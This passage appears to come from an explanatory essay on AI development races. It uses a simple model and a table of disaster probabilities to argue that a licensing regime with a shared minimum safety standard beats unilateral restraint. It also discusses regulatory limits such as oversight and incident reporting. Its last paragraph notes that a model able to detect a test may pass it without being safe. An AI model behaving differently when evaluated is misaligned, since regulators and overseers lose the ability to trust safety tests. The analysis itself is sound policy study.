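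The argument for such a change is that a careful developer who stops may let a careless one take the lead. The argument against it is that a promise with this exception stops binding the developer in a close race, when people need it most. A small extension of the race model shows when each side is right. In this extension, the leader's advantage stays at 0.2 and enmity at 0.5, and the leader insists on a safety level of 0.8 whatever its rivals do.

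| Policy | Chance of disaster with one rival | With two equally capable rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Every team chooses freely | 60% | 60% |
| Only the leader insists on 0.8 | 40% | nearly 100% |
| Every team must meet a minimum of 0.6 | 20% | 20% |

With one rival, the leader's restraint loses it the race but still makes the world safer, because the rival can win without reducing safety as much and can keep a safety level of almost 0.6. However, the leader's expected payoff is 0.3 instead of 0.4, so it will be tempted to abandon the policy. With two evenly matched rivals, restraint backfires, because each lowers its safety level to beat the other until neither has any safety left.

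A common minimum works in both cases. No rival can go below 0.6, so the leader can add its whole lead to the minimum and choose 0.8. This is the basic argument for licensing, in which a government forbids anyone from training or releasing a powerful model without showing that it meets a shared standard. A developer that wants to be careful then loses much less by doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said it would make sense to pace development, which suggests each would be more willing to slow down if the other had to as well.

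A licence only helps if the regulator can measure safety and has authority over every serious competitor. Developers outside its jurisdiction could still fall below the minimum standard, as could a laboratory that trained a model in secret. Measuring safety may be the harder problem. An aviation regulator can count engine shutdowns, but an AI regulator would have to rely largely on tests, and a model that can detect a test may pass it without being safe. The regulator could begin with requirements that are easier to inspect, such as limits on internet access during training, outside monitoring and prompt reports of incidents. It could also set stricter conditions for models that act on their own than for models that only answer questions.
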